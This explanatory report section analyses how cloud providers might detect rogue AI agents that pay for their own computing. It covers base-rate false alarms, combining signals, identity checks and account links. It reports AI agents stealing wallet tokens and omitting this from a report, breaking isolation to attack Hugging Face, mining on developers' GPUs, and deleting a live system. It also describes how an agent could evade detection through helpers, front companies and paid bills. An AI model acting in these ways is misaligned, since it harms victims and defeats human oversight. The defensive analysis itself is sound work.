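A provider's network and hardware records may give weak evidence that a customer is a rogue agent, but how useful that evidence is depends on how common rogue agents are. If nearly every customer is innocent, even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms. The provider also needs known cases to measure its detector's accuracy. It has plenty of known miners but may have no known self-funded agents.

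### Counting the false alarms

Three numbers determine how often an alert is correct. The base rate is the share of all customers who are miners or rogue agents, whichever the provider is looking for. The detection rate is the share of those customers that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent customers that it flags.

In an invented example, a provider has 200,000 customers, of whom 2,000 are unauthorized miners. Its detector flags 90% of the miners and 0.01% of the other customers. That produces 1,800 correct alerts and about 20 false ones, so 99% of the alerts are correct.

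Now suppose that 20 of the 200,000 customers are rogue agents. A detector for agents also finds 90% of them, but it flags 1% of everyone else. It produces 18 correct alerts and about 2,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are correct.

The mining detector has two advantages here. Miners are 100 times as common as agents, and its false-positive rate is 100 times lower. Either advantage alone would bring the share of correct alerts to just under half:

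| Customers to find, of 200,000 | Correct alerts at a 0.01% false-positive rate | Correct alerts at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 99% | 48% |
| 20 | 47% | 0.9% |

The assumed false alarm rates are plausible. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) put the rates of most machine-learning intrusion detectors at around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000. Those detectors classified network activity rather than customers, so the comparison is loose. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 8% of the alerts for agents would be correct. The 0.01% rate assumed for mining may be optimistic, but 90% of the mining alerts would still be correct at 0.10%, the rate one timing-based mining detector had in tests.

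*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates this argument with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. The 20 rogue agents among 200,000 customers are as rare as that disease.

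Axelsson then considered a small computer network that produced a million log records a day and had two break-ins, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector caught every break-in, it would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught 70% of them with the same false-positive rate, that share would fall only to 58%. The detection rate would also matter less than the false-positive rate when looking for the agents. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would add two correct alerts, while halving the false-positive rate would remove 1,000 false ones.

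A detector that never flagged anybody would be 99.99% accurate, so overall accuracy hides this. Erbacher therefore considers accuracy irrelevant in this field. He also warns that researchers' test data usually contain far too many attacks, and cites one dataset in which 40% of the samples were attacks.

### Combining two signals

A provider could try to reduce false alerts by combining weak signals. Suppose the detector above uses network traffic, and the provider adds a check of account records that flags 80% of rogue agents and 2% of innocent customers. If it investigates only customers flagged by both, about 14 of the 18 agents remain, along with 40 of the 2,000 innocent customers. About 26% of the alerts are now correct, up from less than 1%. However, the provider now misses about six of the 20 agents instead of two.

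Bayes' theorem gives a simple rule for such combinations when one writes the chances as odds:

odds after the signal = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-positive rate)

The ratio in brackets measures the strength of the signal, as it did for network connections. For the agents, the steps are:

1. Before any signal, the odds are 20 to 199,980, or about 1 to 10,000.
2. The traffic detector has a ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90, which improves the odds to about 1 to 111.
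3. The account check has a ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.02 = 40, which improves them to about 1 to 2.8, or 26%.

The odds of a miner start at 1 to 99, and a single likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.0001 = 9,000 raises them to about 91 to 1. An agent detector would need a combined likelihood ratio of about 10,000 just to reach even odds.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent among innocent customers and among agents. An innocent customer who triggers the traffic detector must be no more likely than other innocent customers to fail the account check, and the same must be true of agents. This is doubtful. A new company that sells AI agents might call a model all night, rent machines through software and have almost no account history, so it could trigger the traffic detector and fail the account check for the same innocent reason.

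Suppose 30% of the innocent customers flagged for their traffic also failed the account check, instead of 2%. The provider would have 600 false alerts and 14 correct ones, so only about 2% of its alerts would be correct. The account check would add very little, even though its false-positive rate among all customers was still low.

Signals that draw on the same records can also be wrong at the same time. In July 2026, an AWS fault produced absurd billing estimates for many customers. TechSpot's *AWS billing goes haywire* (2026) describes a student in Delhi whose monthly bill, usually $1.28, was estimated at $10.9 billion. A detector for high spending and a detector for sudden growth in spending would both have flagged that student because of the same error, so their agreement would not have been additional evidence of unusual activity.

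### The lack of known cases

Developers of mining detectors can test them on real mining programs, as Gangwal and colleagues did. Providers also learn of real cases when customers complain about their bills, so they can check whether a detector that worked in the laboratory also detects miners set up by other people.

Nothing comparable exists for self-funded rogue agents. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that they could not validate their methods against real incidents of AI systems beyond human control, because nobody had confirmed any. Their statement doesn't show whether anyone had confirmed a case by December 2026. Two well-documented incidents come close, but neither agent paid for its own computing. One of the agents, ROME, mined cryptocurrency on its developers' GPUs.

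The other involved an OpenAI research model that was updating a cryptocurrency trading app. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model needed tokens to pay fees on a test version of the Ethereum network. When it couldn't get free ones, it spent tokens from someone else's wallet without permission. The tokens had little real value, and they paid for a test of the app, not for the model's own computing.

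Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* adds that the model left the source of the funds out of its final report. The incident happened on June 26, 2026, and OpenAI discovered it on September 25. Since OpenAI took three months to discover an incident in its own research, the lack of known cases on public clouds is weak evidence that there are none.

Some cases might also go unrecognized. A cybersecurity professional told Bollinger and colleagues that security teams don't record whether an attack involved AI, because knowing that makes no difference to stopping the attack.

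The shortage affects the three numbers differently. A provider can estimate its false-positive rate by running the detector on its existing customers and assuming that nearly all of them are innocent, but it can't measure the detection rate this way. Researchers could run test agents and count how many the detector finds, but that would only measure how well it finds the kinds of agents they thought to build. One of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees suggested that the earliest rogue AIs might behave strangely, for example by repeating patterns from their training data. Another pointed out that agents increasingly write their own infrastructure for each deployment, so one agent may share no signature with the next.

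Even a few confirmed cases wouldn't help much in measuring how well a detector works. If it found all five of the first five known agents, its true detection rate could still be as low as about 48%, the lower limit of a standard 95% confidence interval. Those five would also probably be easier to find than the rest, because somebody had already noticed them.

The base rate is just as uncertain. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) notes that comparing detectors by their total cost may require an estimate of how common unknown attacks are. The figure of 20 agents is a guess. If there were 200, about 8% of the alerts would be correct, and if there were two, fewer than one in 1,000 would be. The provider couldn't easily infer the number of agents from the number of alerts, because it would get about 2,002 alerts with two agents and 2,000 with none.

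### The record of anomaly detection

A provider without examples of rogue agents can still use anomaly detection, which means describing what normal customers do and flagging anyone who departs from it. AWS used this method against the November 2025 mining campaign.

An AI safety researcher told Bollinger and colleagues that the method was the best available approach to threats nobody has seen, but the security engineer recalled that years of such attempts had never really succeeded. Both could be right, since the best available method may still work badly. Handwritten signatures had worked better for the engineer, but none are available for a self-funded agent that nobody has studied.

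Erbacher's review is consistent with the engineer's recollection, which is only one person's account and not a measurement. He found that false alarm rates had fallen at best about tenfold in the two decades after Axelsson's paper, while the volume of data had grown by much more, so the number of false alarms had probably risen.

Axelsson observed that anyone judging an anomaly detector needs a well-founded idea of normal behavior. Normal behavior is especially hard to describe for cloud customers. A provider's customers include hospitals, game studios and students, and many of them have only recently begun to use AI agents, so a description of normal use from early 2025 could be badly out of date a year later. A self-funded agent that does routine programming and pays a small bill also may not depart from normal use at all.

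### An authorized agent that looked alarming

In May 2026, an AI agent tried to join DN42, a hobbyist network where people practice running the technology behind the internet's main connections. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) includes the messages and chat logs. The agent said its user had asked it to create an index of the network. Its deadline was the following week, when the AWS key its user had provided would expire. Some members worried that it wanted to scan the network for weaknesses. One thought the message didn't sound much like an agent and suspected a scam, so even people who could read the agent's messages weren't sure what it was or what it wanted.

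According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent decided it needed five large AWS machines, each with 48 virtual processors and a very fast network connection. It also ordered other services, including load balancers, which spread traffic among machines. It then applied its setup template repeatedly, which duplicated all of this. A day later, the operator noticed a card charge of $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the online community estimated that a $5-a-month machine could have done the job.

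The agent wasn't rogue, because a person had given it the task and the key, and then shut it down. But it would have looked highly suspicious to a provider searching for rogue agents, because it ordered expensive machines in a burst, kept duplicating them, and intended to scan other people's computers. An API-backed rogue agent on a $20-a-month machine would take about 27 years to spend as much on cloud computing as this agent did in a day.

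Other bills show how little spending reveals about who is in charge.

| Case | What the bills showed | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| DN42 agent | $6,531 in about a day | An operator who had authorized it |
| Small agency on AWS | $14,000 in a day, against a usual $10 to $15 a month | Attackers who had stolen its keys to run AI models |
| Journalist's coding agent | $5 charges, more than 20 on some days, and nearly $500 in all | The journalist, who had left it running |
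| Amazon project using a Claude model | $1.8 million, 860% over budget | Amazon's own staff |
| API-backed rogue agent (hypothetical) | About $20 a month for the machine, paid on time | Nobody |

The agency's case also comes from InfoQ. The journalist was Albergotti (2026), who explains in *AI makes mistakes, too* that the agent got stuck in a loop and reviewed the same data repeatedly while he was traveling. Jacobs reports in *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project*, citing the Financial Times, that the overspending went undetected for five months. Amazon knew the project's purpose and budget, which a cloud provider usually doesn't know about a customer.

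InfoQ points out that in the two AWS cases, the card charge revealed the problem before AWS did. AWS's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, although its activity logs record an order for a machine within minutes. A faster alert would have saved the DN42 operator money, but it would still have been a false alarm if taken as evidence of a rogue agent.

### The cost of a wrong suspension

When a provider wrongly stops a suspected miner, the damage can be small. Security software can end one program and leave the rest of the machine running. If the customer had permission to mine, they can restart the program and lose only a few coins. A program that wasn't mining might lose unfinished work. But the provider can tell the customer which memory pattern or pool address caused the alert, and the customer can explain it.

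A rogue agent runs no forbidden program that the provider could stop, so the provider would have to suspend a machine or the whole account. Doing this to a business by mistake could take its website offline and cut it off from its own records. The mistake would be hard to defend if the business had paid every bill and broken no rule.

The difference in error rates matters even if a wrongly stopped customer loses the same amount, say $5,000, whether the provider suspected mining or a rogue agent. In the earlier example, acting on every mining alert would stop 1,800 miners and cost 20 innocent customers $100,000 in total, or about $56 per miner stopped. Acting on every alert for rogue agents would stop 18 agents and cost 2,000 innocent customers $10 million in total, or about $556,000 per agent stopped. If wrongly stopping a suspected miner costs the customer only $50, the mining figure falls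 to 56 cents.

Someone who expected a rogue agent to cause millions of dollars of harm might consider $556,000 a reasonable price. But suspending the agent's account might achieve little, since an agent with money left could open another, as Parks allegedly did. The provider would also lose customers because of mistaken suspensions, while most of the benefit would go to other people.

### Whether a follow-up question is enough

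A defender of the mining precedent can reply that an alert needn't lead to a suspension. It could just prompt a closer look or a question to the customer, and then false alarms would do little harm.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that attackers run with tools already on a victim's computer. The detector produced far more false positives than the researchers expected, which they attributed to the rarity of malicious commands. They still preferred to have human analysts sort through the extra alerts, because adjusting the detector to reduce them could make it miss real attacks.

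A provider with 200,000 customers could also afford the labor. Erbacher assumes that an analyst handles 12 alerts an hour. At that rate, one person could get through the 2,018 alerts in the example in about 168 hours, or roughly four working weeks.

It is less clear that the analyst would find the agents. Erbacher notes that researchers often assume, without testing it, that analysts can dismiss most false alarms at a glance. Axelsson expected that staff who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms, even when there were few enough to investigate. An analyst in the example would see one real agent in every 112 alerts, and might not recognize it. The analyst can quickly check a mining alert by looking for a mining program on the machine, but an analyst who clears a rogue agent by mistake may never find out.

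Asking the customer works well when an account has an owner who would object. The victim of a hijacked account can say that they didn't order the machines, and the DN42 operator would probably have welcomed the question. A self-funded agent controls its own account, so it would be the one to answer, and it could truthfully give the same answer as many businesses.

The follow-up is another signal, so the odds rule applies to it as well. Suppose 5% of the innocent customers fail to give a satisfactory answer, perhaps because they miss the email, and 10% of the agents also fail. The provider would then have 100 innocent customers and about two agents left. Its alerts would be correct about 2% of the time instead of 1%, but it would have cleared 16 of the 18 agents it had flagged. To raise the odds from 1:111 to even, it would need a check that, for example, 90% of rogue agents but only 0.8%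 of innocent customers failed.

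## Which signals would remain

A self-funded agent can truthfully describe the model it runs and the work it does, but it can't truthfully name a person responsible for it, because there isn't one. The remaining signals therefore come mostly from the people and companies that opened its account, paid it, sold it other services, or were harmed by its actions. These signals are weaker than a connection to a mining pool, but a provider could strengthen several of them by changing its rules.

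### What identity checks can establish

Customer identification ("know your customer" or KYC) means checking who a customer is, and sometimes who owns or controls it. US banks have had to do this since 2003, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Seeks Comment On Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024). If cloud providers did the same, an agent would have to present false documents or have a person or company stand in for it. Using false documents would reintroduce some of the fraud that is absent when an agent pays its bills.

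Providers already hold much of the information such a check needs. Heim and colleagues looked at the privacy policies of large providers (AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft) and smaller ones (CoreWeave, FluidStack and Lambda Labs). These companies may collect phone numbers, government-issued identity documents and tax identifiers, along with the customer's time zone, language and device type. But a company doesn't necessarily require every customer to provide everything listed in its privacy policy. Parks opened many accounts under different names in 2021, so at least two providers' checks were easy to satisfy then. Customers who reach Cloudflare through Stripe don't prove their identity to Cloudflare, because Stripe vouches for them.

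Heim and colleagues proposed strict identity checks only for customers who rent enough hardware to train the most advanced models. There are few such customers, so a provider could investigate each one thoroughly. Banks investigate high-risk clients in a similar way, and may commission intelligence reports on a company's "beneficial owner," the person or entity that ultimately owns or controls it. Heim and colleagues thought providers might need such measures against a well-resourced customer that was hiding its identity.

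A rogue agent would be far too small to qualify. Suppose investigating a company's owners costs $2,000, an invented figure. Investigating ten very large customers would cost $20,000, while investigating all 200,000 customers of the provider in the earlier example would cost $400 million. One investigation would use up more than eight years of revenue from a customer with a $20-a-month machine.

A cheap document check could still be useful, because a provider can refuse service after a failed check until the customer sends a valid document, without deciding whether the customer is a rogue agent. An honest customer can usually send one, so a false alarm does much less harm than a wrongful suspension.

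### US law in December 2026

The United States came close to requiring identity checks for small cloud accounts. In January 2021, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Secretary of Commerce to propose these checks for foreign customers. The US Department of Commerce (2024) published a proposed rule three years later, which also drew on President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The government's main concern was foreign hackers who rented American servers. Mondaq explains that hackers can easily switch servers, which makes them harder to trace, and that foreign companies reselling American cloud services generally don't track who their customers are.

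Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024) explains that providers would have had to identify the beneficial owner of every account, American or foreign, and meet further requirements for foreign customers. Ankura's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* lists the minimum information, which included the customer's name, address, phone number and internet addresses, and the means and source of payment. The rule defined cloud services as computing resources on which customers can run software of their choice. The definition set no minimum size, so it would apparently have covered an API-backed agent's small machine.

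The proposal seems never to have become law. Public comments closed on April 29, 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists the proposal's status from that date as "processing consultation." AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, which summarizes a March 2025 copy of the document, also lists it as proposed but not enacted. The 2023 order ended in January 2025, but the identity checks had a separate basis in the 2021 order. The website of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, describes that order as directing the department to propose KYC requirements.

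Newer US rules require some customer checks, but they are meant to keep advanced chips from companies in China and certain other countries. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows some chip exports to China if the recipient uses "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) reports that a broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. A chip supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center outside the United States rents more than 12 million units of "total processing performance," a measure of chip speed, to companies based in, or owned from, China, Macau and other listed countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs would exceed this limit. A self-hosted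 agent with sixteen H100s would have about 2% of that number, and it also wouldn't be a Chinese company.

The rule could still affect an agent indirectly. Chip suppliers must find out how foreign data centers screen their customers, and the screening must check whether any customer is owned or controlled from a listed country. If a data center won't provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A data center might therefore ask even a small customer who owns it. But the data center would be looking for owners in the listed countries, so a company with a local owner would pass.

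| Rule | Who would have to be identified | Status in December 2026 | Relevance to a self-funded agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 cloud proposal | Owners of all accounts at US providers | Apparently never completed | High if it had taken effect, even for small accounts |
| January 2026 export conditions | Remote users of certain chips exported to China | Issued | Limited to those chips |
| November 2026 remote-access rule | Data center customers outside the US with owners in listed countries | In force | Indirect, through questions about ownership |

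The November rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it this authority but that Congress has not passed. Even if the rule survives, it does not apply to data centers inside the United States, so none of the three measures currently requires a US provider to find out who is behind a small account on a machine there.

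### Human helpers and front companies

A person can pass an identity check with genuine documents and then let an agent use the account. The check confirms that the person exists, but not that they control how the account is used. They might be someone the agent has paid or deceived, or a former operator who has stopped monitoring the agent.

A company creates a similar difficulty because it can hold an account in its own name. Checking the beneficial owner is meant to reveal the person behind the company, but if that person signs whatever the agent sends, the provider will get an accurate name without learning that an agent is making the decisions. Parks operated the companies whose email addresses he used, so checking that they existed and belonged to him might have found nothing wrong.

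The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that knowing one's own customers may no longer be enough under the November rule, because it also covers services that reach restricted companies through intermediaries. Data centers may need to ask about their customers' customers. A cloud provider looking for agents would have to do the same if a helper rented the machines and gave an agent access.

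Identity checks also become outdated. The programmer who died in the earlier example could have passed the strictest possible check when opening the account, because the agent became rogue only afterward. A provider would need to repeat the check from time to time and require the person named on the account to take part, which nobody could do on the programmer's behalf.

Helpers do give investigators a lead. An identified helper can answer questions, may face legal consequences, and might turn against the agent. Heim and colleagues value customer records partly because the records help investigators work out who was responsible after an incident. An agent that needed many accounts might also need many helpers, any of whom could report it. If a helper really supervised the agent and accepted responsibility for it, the agent would no longer be rogue.

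### Where the money came from

A provider can see how a customer pays, but usually not how the customer got the money. When a customer pays by card, the provider learns whether the payment succeeded, while the bank may know who holds the account and who has been paying into it. The 2024 proposal would have made providers record the source of payment, but an agent that earned its money through a freelancing website could name an ordinary source.

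Investigators could learn more by combining financial records with other evidence. Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking at unusual bills and patterns in computing purchases. However, they found that no single institution combines such financial information with network and institutional records to look for AI systems beyond human control.

Bitcoin and Ethereum each record every transfer on a public blockchain, where anyone can see the sending and receiving addresses, the amount and the time. If somebody reports a theft, investigators can follow the stolen coins from one address to the next, perhaps as far as a cloud provider. An exchange that identifies its customers may be able to name the customer behind one of the addresses.

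A blockchain does not show who controls an address, whether the controller is a person or a program, or what a payment was for. When money passes through a company that pools its customers' funds, investigators need the company's records to trace it further. Monero also hides the amounts and addresses. Sysdig's researchers still linked about 40 Monero coins to TeamTNT's wallets, but it remained unclear whether TeamTNT was a group or one person.

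A public record also doesn't alert anyone by itself. When OpenAI's research model spent tokens from someone else's wallet in June 2026, the transfer should have appeared on the test network's public blockchain almost immediately, but OpenAI didn't discover it until three months later.

Paying in cryptocurrency is weak evidence that a customer is a rogue agent, even if agents prefer to pay this way. Suppose that 60% of rogue agents and 1% of other customers do so. The ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.01 = 60, which would raise the odds in the earlier example from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 167. If the provider flagged everyone who paid in cryptocurrency, it would flag 12 agents and about 2,000 innocent customers. The ratio would fall if more innocent customers began using payment systems built for agents.

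Tracing is therefore most useful when the money is stolen, because it can then prove a crime and give the provider a reason to act whether or not an AI was involved. Tracing honest earnings would lead only to the customers who paid for the agent's work.

### Links between accounts

Providers can look for accounts that share a payment card, a device, an internet address or a pattern of setting up machines. A provider that had just suspended one of Parks's accounts could have checked the next one for these similarities. The method could work equally well against an agent that opened a new account after losing an old one. It would not detect an agent that kept a single account and used it without attracting attention, because there would be no earlier account to compare it with.

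An agent that copied itself would be easier to notice. If a provider has a chance q of identifying any one copy in a given month, its chance of identifying at least one of n copies is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 2%, the provider would have a 2% chance of finding a single agent, a 28% chance of finding at least one of 16 copies, and a 73% chance of finding at least one of 64. If the accounts shared a card or device, finding one could lead the provider to the rest.

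The formula assumes that the provider has an independent chance to notice each copy. But the copies would probably run the same program, so if the provider overlooked one because its behavior seemed ordinary, it would tend to overlook the others too. The chance of finding any of the 64 could then be close to 2%. Copying helps the provider most when the copies make different mistakes, or when the growth in their number is itself unusual.

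If an agent earned $25 a day more than it spent and a copy cost $750 to start, it could afford one after 30 days. If every copy did equally well, there would be 64 agents after six months, though competition for the same jobs would probably slow this growth. An agent whose only goal was to keep operating would have no need to copy itself, except to guard against losing an account.

Bollinger and colleagues consider replication across different computers a valuable sign, but one that is hard for outsiders to observe without special access from regulators. Outsiders can search old records of which domain names led to which addresses, and public logs of the certificates that websites use for encryption. These might reveal an agent that created a website for each copy, but an agent that only made outgoing connections might not appear in either.

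A provider has better records, but only for its own customers. Copies of an agent spread over ten providers could look like ten unrelated accounts. Heim and colleagues noticed that AI developers might similarly divide their work among providers to avoid regulation. They compared this to "structuring," in which criminals split one bank transfer into several small ones to stay below a reporting limit, and recommended that providers report in a standard form so that someone could combine the reports. However, their proposal concerned very large workloads, and combining the records of every small customer would intrude much more on privacy.

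Innocent customers also have linked accounts. A company may give each team its own account, and a web designer may open one for every client. Software that opens accounts for its users could make many of those accounts look alike. A cluster is therefore much stronger evidence if the provider has already established that one of its accounts is fraudulent.

### Complaints from people an agent harms

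If an agent attacks another computer, the victim may find the attacker's IP address in its logs and report it to the cloud provider that owns the address. The provider can then stop the attack without knowing whether a person or an AI carried it out. The complaint is good evidence of abuse, but it does not show whether anyone was in charge of the agent.

Other kinds of harm are harder to trace, because the victims may not know which cloud provider the agent used. If they complained to an email service or freelancing website, that company would have to identify the provider and forward the complaints.

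Bollinger and colleagues count reports from the public among their highest-rated signs. They cite the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which searches publicly shared conversations with AI systems for scheming, deception and similar behavior, and has documented hundreds of incidents. These reports could show that a model tends to behave in worrying ways, but a conversation posted online rarely contains anything that would lead a cloud provider to a particular account.

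How soon people complain depends on the harm. Bollinger and colleagues describe an AWS coding agent that was supposed to fix a routine bug in December 2025 but decided to delete and rebuild the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. An outage like that is hard to miss, but an agent that did its paid work properly and paid its bills would give nobody a reason to complain.

### How two incidents of 2026 came to light

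In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the attack, which lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

The victim therefore announced the attack four days before OpenAI, which was running the agents, connected them to it. The operation was too large to overlook easily. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They were among about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

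OpenAI took much longer, 91 days, to discover that its research model had spent someone else's tokens. The tokens had little real value, so their owner may have had little reason to investigate the loss. Two incidents can't establish a typical delay, but it makes sense that a break-in at a large company would be discovered sooner than a nearly worthless theft.

Both sets of agents ran on the systems of their developer, OpenAI, which could examine those systems and the agents' records once it had reason to look. A public cloud provider ordinarily can't read a customer's agent logs, so it would probably have more trouble establishing what an agent had done and why. If a complaint included an internet address, though, the provider could go directly to the right machine.

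### The account holder's reply

An agent that controls its account can answer a provider's emails, so whether contacting it is useful depends on what the provider asks for. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could ask customers to justify their activities or provide evidence, as banks do when a transaction looks suspicious. A plausible explanation might satisfy such a request. Parks deflected his providers' questions while hiding an ordinary fraud.

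A provider would learn more by asking the person who originally passed the identity check to appear again, for example on a video call with the same documents. The possible results differ:

- The owner of a hijacked account could say that the activity was not theirs.
- Nobody could appear for the programmer who died.
- An agent that had used a stranger's documents might have nobody to present, unless it could fake the call.
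- A willing helper could appear and lie.
- An employee of an institution could honestly confirm that the account was authorized, without having checked what the agent was doing.

The check would thus work best against abandoned agents and agents using stolen identities, but not against agents with cooperative helpers. Whether a provider could use it at scale would depend largely on how many honest customers would fail it, which nobody appears to have tested.

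Providers also have to decide how to treat customers who don't respond. Under the November rule, a chip supplier must presume that a foreign data center is serving restricted companies if the data center won't supply enough information to rule it out. A cloud provider could adopt a milder version and check further when a customer doesn't respond. If it contacted all 200,000 customers once a year and 1% of the honest ones missed the deadline, about 2,000 honest customers would face some restriction.

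Instead of suspending a customer, a provider can slow a workload or limit the customer's computing while it investigates, as Heim and colleagues note. Most honest customers could then resolve the matter with little loss. A slower machine might do little to stop an API-backed agent, because its model runs elsewhere, but the agent would face the same deadline for a repeat identity check as any other customer.

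### Warnings from model companies and other providers

A model company can read the requests an API-backed agent sends and the replies it receives, which are much more informative than encrypted traffic. The experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed thought an AI system's output was the best behavioral evidence. They recommended looking for work far more thorough than a task requires and for great sophistication in pursuit of a trivial goal.

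The agent that tried to join DN42 shows how this could go wrong. It was too thorough, but a person had authorized it. The recommendation also rests on expert judgment, not tests.

If a model company became suspicious, it could tell the cloud provider which internet address had sent the requests, and when. The provider could look up who was renting that address at the time, then check that customer's identity and other accounts. This would add evidence the model company lacked to what it could learn from the agent's requests, which the provider lacked. If the requests came through a reseller or relay, its operator would have to cooperate too.

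The model company could also act alone by revoking the agent's API key. The agent's program would keep running on the cloud machine but would be unable to reason, at least until the agent obtained another key or switched to a different model. Revoking the key may be more effective than anything the cloud provider could do. A self-hosted agent doesn't rely on a model company's API, though the developer of an unreleased model might warn cloud providers if somebody stole its weights.

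Bollinger and colleagues expect this kind of information to become more important, and the theft of model weights to become a less central concern, because AI systems increasingly improve their results by doing more computing for each answer. An agent that relies on a leading model may therefore depend heavily on API access. An agent that could manage with a smaller model would again be an exception.

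Cloud providers already exchange information with other companies to prevent fraud and reduce credit risk, according to Heim and colleagues. An agent that pays honestly might never appear in those exchanges. Sharing more would require companies to agree on what counts as suspicious and to comply with privacy laws that differ between countries. The independent monitors that Bollinger and colleagues recommend would get their funding from outside the AI industry, so they might be more willing than competing companies to look for harm to other people.

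A warning from a model company adds little if it rests on evidence the cloud provider already has. For example, the provider's own network records would show that an account sent requests all night. A report that the agent had described escaping from its operator would be much more useful, and only a company that could read the agent's messages could make it.

### The signals compared

In the table, a strong signal would usually justify an investigation by itself. A weak signal needs support from other evidence. A signal is absent if the miner or agent does not have to produce it. The table covers agents that do only inference and miners that use stolen or unpaid machines.

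The entries marked † are based on recorded cases, tests or detectors in use, all of which concern mining. The other entries are based on reasoning, although tests support some of their assumptions, such as that GPU readings can identify inference. The closest case to an agent using stolen computing is the theft of the small agency's keys to run AI models. People carried out that theft, and a card charge exposed it.

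| Signal | Unauthorized mining | Agent on stolen computing | Paying self-hosted agent | Paying API-backed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program found in memory | Strong†: known code and constants | Weak: honest customers run similar programs | Weak: honest customers run similar programs | Weak: honest customers run similar programs |
| Fingerprint of an unreleased model | Absent: no model | Weak: finds only exact copies | Weak: finds only exact copies | Absent: model runs elsewhere |
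| Monitoring software inside the machine | Strong†: identifies mining programs | Weak: owner may not have it | Absent: agent need not install it | Absent: agent need not install it |
| Billing complaints and debts | Strong†: someone loses money | Strong: someone loses money | Absent: bills are paid | Absent: bills are paid |
| Signs of a hijacked account | Strong†: unusual access | Strong: same kind of break-in | Absent: uses its own account | Absent: uses its own account |
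| Unusual orders | Strong†: sudden large orders | Weak: may need few machines | Weak: no past orders to compare | Absent: one small machine |
| Connection to a mining pool | Strong†: few others connect | Absent: no pool needed | Absent: no pool needed | Absent: no pool needed |
| Connection to a model service | Absent: no model needed | Weak: many others connect | Absent: runs its own model | Weak: many others connect |
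| Size and timing of traffic | Strong†: recognizable pool traffic | Weak: may reveal only the task | Weak: may reveal only the task | Weak: may reveal only the task |
| Processor and GPU readings | Strong†: repeats one algorithm | Weak: inference is common | Weak: inference is common | Absent: little local computing |
| Rule against the computation | Strong†: Google Cloud forbids it | Absent: inference is allowed | Absent: inference is allowed | Absent: inference is allowed |
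| Customer identification | Weak: account may be a victim's | Weak: account may be a victim's | Weak: helper or front company | Weak: small accounts get less scrutiny |
| Origin of funds | Absent: thief need not pay | Absent: agent need not pay | Weak: honest income looks ordinary | Weak: honest income looks ordinary |
| Links between accounts | Strong†: AWS connected many attacks | Weak: stronger if it spreads | Weak: may use one account | Weak: may use one account |
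| Complaints from outsiders | Weak: mining harms few outsiders | Weak: harm must be traceable | Weak: harm must be traceable | Weak: harm must be traceable |
| Reply when contacted | Strong: victim denies the activity | Strong: victim denies the activity | Weak: agent or helper can reply | Weak: agent or helper can reply |
| Warnings from other companies | Weak: others see only part | Weak: others see only part | Weak: no model supplier to warn | Weak: depends on sharing data |
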